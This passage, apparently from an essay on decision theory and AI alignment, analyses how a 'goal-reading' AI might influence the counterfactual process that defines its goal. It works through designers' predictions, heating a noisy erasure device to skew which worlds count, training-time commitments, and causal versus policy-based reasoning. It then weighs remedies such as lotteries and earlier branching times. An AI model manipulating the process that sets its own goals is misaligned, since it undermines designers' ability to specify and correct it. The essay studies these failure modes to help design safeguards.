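The designers don't have to be very good predictors. If they are right with probability r, policy a is worth 3.6 × (2r − 1) units more than b before any waste, which is 2.88 units at 90% accuracy, 0.72 at 60%, and nothing at 50%. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call it a common misconception that such problems arise only with perfect predictors. In their example, programmers who know an AI's inner workings can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

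Some of the earlier safeguards make the problem worse. A relay fault that looks ordinary gives people a good reason to plan in advance for a failed launch, and those plans can depend on what they expect of the AI. Careful testing makes those expectations more accurate.

If designers predict that the AI will waste 2 units in the hospitals to influence their choice of writers, they can choose the writers differently or refuse to launch the AI. The incentive is most dangerous when designers can predict what the AI will do but don't understand why.

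### What the AI knows about the prediction

The designers probably wrote their prediction down. If an evidential AI reads after the launch that they predicted a, it puts the probability of u at 0.8 whichever policy it follows. It no longer gains anything by starting in the hospitals, just as an evidential reasoner takes both boxes when she can see the million. Designers can therefore remove this AI's incentive by giving it complete records of what they predicted and planned.

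This doesn't work for a policy-based AI. It still chooses *a*, because it follows the policy that would have been best before it read anything. The theories divide the same way on counterfactual mugging, the puzzle about paying $100 after losing a coin toss. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, evidential reasoning recommends keeping the $100, while updateless decision theory, a policy-based theory, recommends paying.

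Commenters on Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, the post that introduced the puzzle, objected that somebody might just as easily reward people for refusing to pay. If both kinds of predictor are equally likely, a reasoner has no general reason to pay. A goal-reading AI can't rely on this objection, because it knows who tried to predict it and can often find out what they did as a result.

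Correlations that involve no prediction can also mislead an evidential AI. Suppose that bold companies tend to build bold AI systems, and that people in countries with bold companies tend to write u. If the AI acts boldly, this is evidence that it comes from such a country, so it has a reason to take risks merely to get that evidence. It would have less reason to do so if it knew more about its origins, because its behaviour would then give it less new evidence about them.

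| How the AI reasons | Counts a prediction of its policy? | Counts a shared cause, such as company culture? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | No |
| Evidential | Yes, until it knows the prediction | Yes, until it knows the cause |
| Policy-based | Yes, even if it knows the prediction | No |

A related puzzle arises when the calculation that defines the goal contains a model of the AI itself, as a simulated deliberator's reasoning might.

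### When the policy affects the event

If the AI can change the probability of E, it can change which worlds count as switched-off worlds, even without influencing the people in them.

Suppose that the AI runs for a while before a noisy device decides whether to erase its answer, and that heavy computation warms the device and makes an erasure more likely. People will write u in 20% of possible histories and v in 80%, and the AI can see from the news which is coming. If it computes hard enough in the u histories to make an erasure ten times as likely there, then

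P(u | E) = (0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.71

Nobody has changed their mind, but u was a minority answer and is now the usual one. If ε was one in a billion, the overall probability of an erasure is still only 2.8 in a billion, so the designers could watch for centuries without noticing the difference. The rarer E is, the smaller the disturbance needed to change the result, so a very small ε requires a very well isolated source of noise.

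Noise on the launch wire is out of the AI's reach, but people's predictions can affect its probability too. Imagine designers who use a noisier switch if they expect policy b, because it worries them. They set ε to one in a thousand if they predict b and one in a billion if they predict a. Even if the AI follows a, so that they predict b only 10% of the time, the share of switched-off worlds in which they predicted b is

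(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.99999

An AI that doesn't know the prediction would take its goal almost entirely from people who expected b. It would then gain almost nothing by choosing one policy over the other, but its goal would come from an unrepresentative group. If the AI can read both the prediction and the value of ε in the records, this problem disappears, because E is equally likely in all the histories the AI still considers possible. Designers can also avoid the problem by fixing ε before they make any predictions.

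### Why studying the past is not influence

A goal-reading AI has to study the shared history to work out what people would have written. Its estimate of P(u) may change a lot as it reads old letters, opinion polls and meeting minutes. This doesn't violate the condition, because the reading changes the AI's beliefs about the answer but not the answer itself. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from the shared history to what people write in the switched-off world and another runs from the shared history to what the AI reads, but no arrow runs from the reading back to the history.

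The numbers show the difference. Take the earlier clue that is right 75% of the time. It suggests u with probability 0.35, which raises the AI's estimate of P(u) from 0.2 to about 0.43, and v with probability 0.65, which lowers the estimate to about 0.08. The average is

0.35 × 0.43 + 0.65 × 0.08 ≈ 0.2

which is where the AI started. An AI that reasons correctly can't expect its research to favour u, however it chooses what to read. If it could say in advance that a certain action would raise its average estimate, that action would be doing something other than collecting evidence.

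The case of the chess player who swapped the rewards showed that an unchanged average isn't enough. Each possible shared history also has to lead to the same answers whether or not the AI studies it.

This argument has two limits. An AI that reasons badly could mislead itself, for example by reading only letters that favour u and then forgetting how it chose them. The research also has to take place after the branching time, because an AI that interviews people before then may change their views in both worlds.

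### Building in causal reasoning

Causal reasoning seems to solve the problem of prediction, since a causal AI treats everything before its launch as settled, but designers would have to make sure that training produces such an AI. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle that counts non-causal connections could give the same answers in training as a causal one and behave differently only when that brings some benefit.

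A causal graph also doesn't determine what the AI should treat as its choice. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws Newcomb's problem with no arrow from the action to the prediction, because the prediction comes first. But it draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, because replacing that theory before the predictor studied it could change the prediction. An AI that intervenes on its action in this graph ignores the prediction, but one that intervenes on its decision theory doesn't. Designers who want the first kind of AI have to specify that it intervenes on its action.

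Even then, a causal AI may not know whether its designers have already predicted its behaviour. They might make the prediction by running the AI in a realistic test that it cannot tell from the launch. If it chooses a in the test, it causes the designers to predict a and raises the probability of u from 0.2 to 0.8, which is worth 3.6 units. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that it is in the test, and it cares about the world outside the test, choosing a is worth 1.8 units by purely causal reasoning.

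*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) extends this idea to predictors who don't run the agent. It argues that an agent who is sure a prediction will match its action should perhaps think that it might itself be the prediction. If that is right, telling an AI to reason causally achieves much less than it seems to, because the designers would also have to get it to take for granted that it is the launched AI.

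Causal reasoning can be unstable too, because expecting to follow one policy can make the other look better. Suppose that policy a lets the AI produce only v and policy b only u, while the designers' predictions work as before. If the AI expects to follow a, it puts the probability of u at 0.74, so b is worth 7.4 and a about 1. If it switches to b, it has to lower that probability to 0.26, so b is worth 2.6 and a is worth 2.96. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines the same kind of instability in a version of Newcomb's problem that includes a bet on the prediction.

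### Whether causal reasoning lasts

An AI capable enough to rewrite itself might replace its causal reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein worked out what a causal reasoner would choose instead. If it expected to be copied and made to play against the copy, it would commit beforehand to cooperating, because the commitment would cause the copy to cooperate too. In general, a causal reasoner at time t would rewrite itself to do well on all predictions that people make from t onwards, but it would still ignore its connection to predictions they made earlier.

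They illustrate this with an example of blackmail. A researcher has an AI's original source code, and also a virus that would cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the code shows that the AI would pay. The AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. But it reasons that nothing it does now can change the code the researcher already has, so it doesn't rewrite itself. The researcher works this out, releases the virus and gets the money.

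Soares and Fallenstein see this as a serious flaw, but the designers of a goal-reading AI could use it. If the AI first runs after the branching time, every prediction in the shared history was made before it ran. A causal AI would keep treating those predictions as settled even after rewriting itself.

The order of events is therefore critical. Suppose training begins in January, the designers choose the writers in March, and the branching time is in June. In January, a causal AI that can rewrite itself sees the March prediction as something it can still affect. So it commits to policy a, the designers notice and choose hospital staff as the writers, and the AI keeps the commitment after launch. If E could have stopped training from starting, the January AI would not have existed in the switched-off world, and its commitment could not have affected the writers there.

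However, anyone with the original code of an AI that ignores old predictions can easily blackmail it, so its owners would have good reason to correct the flaw. If they did so by making the AI policy-based, it would start counting the designers' predictions again.

A property "tiles" if it persists when an agent modifies itself or builds successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory. These theories are attractive partly because an agent has less reason to abandon them, but an agent using them also takes into account predictions of its policy, which a goal-reading design needs to avoid.

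### Making the AI ignore the connection

Designers could have the AI ignore one particular connection instead of choosing a decision theory for everything it does. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes a modified causal decision theory, intended to prevent deception, in which the agent acts as though its decisions had no influence on other agents. Such an AI would see no way to affect the people who choose the writers, whether by persuading them or by being predictable.

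Taken literally, this is far too broad. An AI that works in a hospital has to expect nurses to respond to what it tells them. It also has to plan around its own later choices, which are an agent's choices too. Designers would want the AI to ignore its influence on people only while it works out what its goal is. Armstrong's rule for two oracles has a similar limit, but the rule might not last, since an agent that follows it would want a successor that doesn't.

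Ignoring a connection is more likely to last if it is part of what the AI values than if it is a false belief. A capable AI will tend to correct false beliefs, but it has no general reason to change its values. For example, designers could estimate that people in the switched-off world would write u with probability 0.2 and put that number directly into the AI's utility function:

W = 0.2 × u + 0.8 × v

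This AI has no reason to wish that people had predicted something else. A different prediction might have led the designers to write different numbers, but the AI judges that possibility by the numbers it has. But it also has no reason to find out what people would really have written, so it works for v and never corrects a mistake in the designers' estimate.

Designers can also break the connection themselves by choosing the writers by lot from the whole population. Their prediction then no longer determines who writes on the sheet. Expectations about the AI could still affect what people write through the public mood, but much less. If people write u with probability 0.50 when the designers predict a and 0.45 when they predict b, then policy a is worth only 6 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.24 units more than b, compared with 2.88 before. This remedy works however the AI reasons, and the AI can't remove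 it by rewriting itself.

### Choosing the branching time

The simplest way to keep the AI out of the shared history is to end that history sooner. Each earlier branching time excludes more of the AI's possible influence:

| Where E can intervene | What can still carry the AI's influence into the switched-off world |
|---|---|
| After the AI has answered | The AI's own work, its training and tests, and predictions of its behaviour |
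| At the launch | Training and tests, and predictions of its behaviour |
| Before the first training run | Predictions based on the design |
| Before anyone designs the AI | General expectations about AI |

The last row never becomes completely empty, because people were making predictions about advanced AI long before anybody could build it. But general predictions about AI are little help in working out whether a particular system will start in the hospitals, so the incentive shrinks as the accuracy of people's predictions falls towards that of a guess.

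An earlier branching time also gives the two worlds longer to diverge. If E stops a project three years before the planned launch, the staff go to other jobs, the money goes elsewhere and the public never hears about the AI. The AI has to predict three years of the switched-off world, which nobody in the actual world can observe, before it can predict the deliberation. If the deliberation starts right after E instead, people make their decisions without knowing anything the actual world learned in those three years.

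To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that predictions of the AI's policy are less accurate the earlier people make them, and that the AI's picture of the switched-off world becomes less accurate as the worlds diverge. As before, people write u with probability 0.8 if the designers predict a and 0.2 if they predict b. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Branching time | Accuracy of the designers' prediction | How far the choice of policy moves P(u) | Chance that the AI correctly infers what people wrote |
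|---|---|---|---|
| At the launch | 90% | 48 percentage points | 95% |
| Two years earlier | 70% | 24 percentage points | 85% |
| Five years earlier | 55% | 6 percentage points | 70% |

On these figures, moving the branching time back five years removes seven-eighths of the AI's influence but raises the AI's chance of getting the answer wrong from 5% to 30%. Which date is better depends on the AI. If it reasons causally and first runs after the branching time, it won't exploit the designers' predictions, and there is little reason to go back further than the start of training. If it is policy-based, or if nobody knows how it reasons, an earlier date is more useful. Choosing the writers by lot reduces the need for an earlier date, because it weakens the effect of the prediction without lengthening the period the AI has to imagine.
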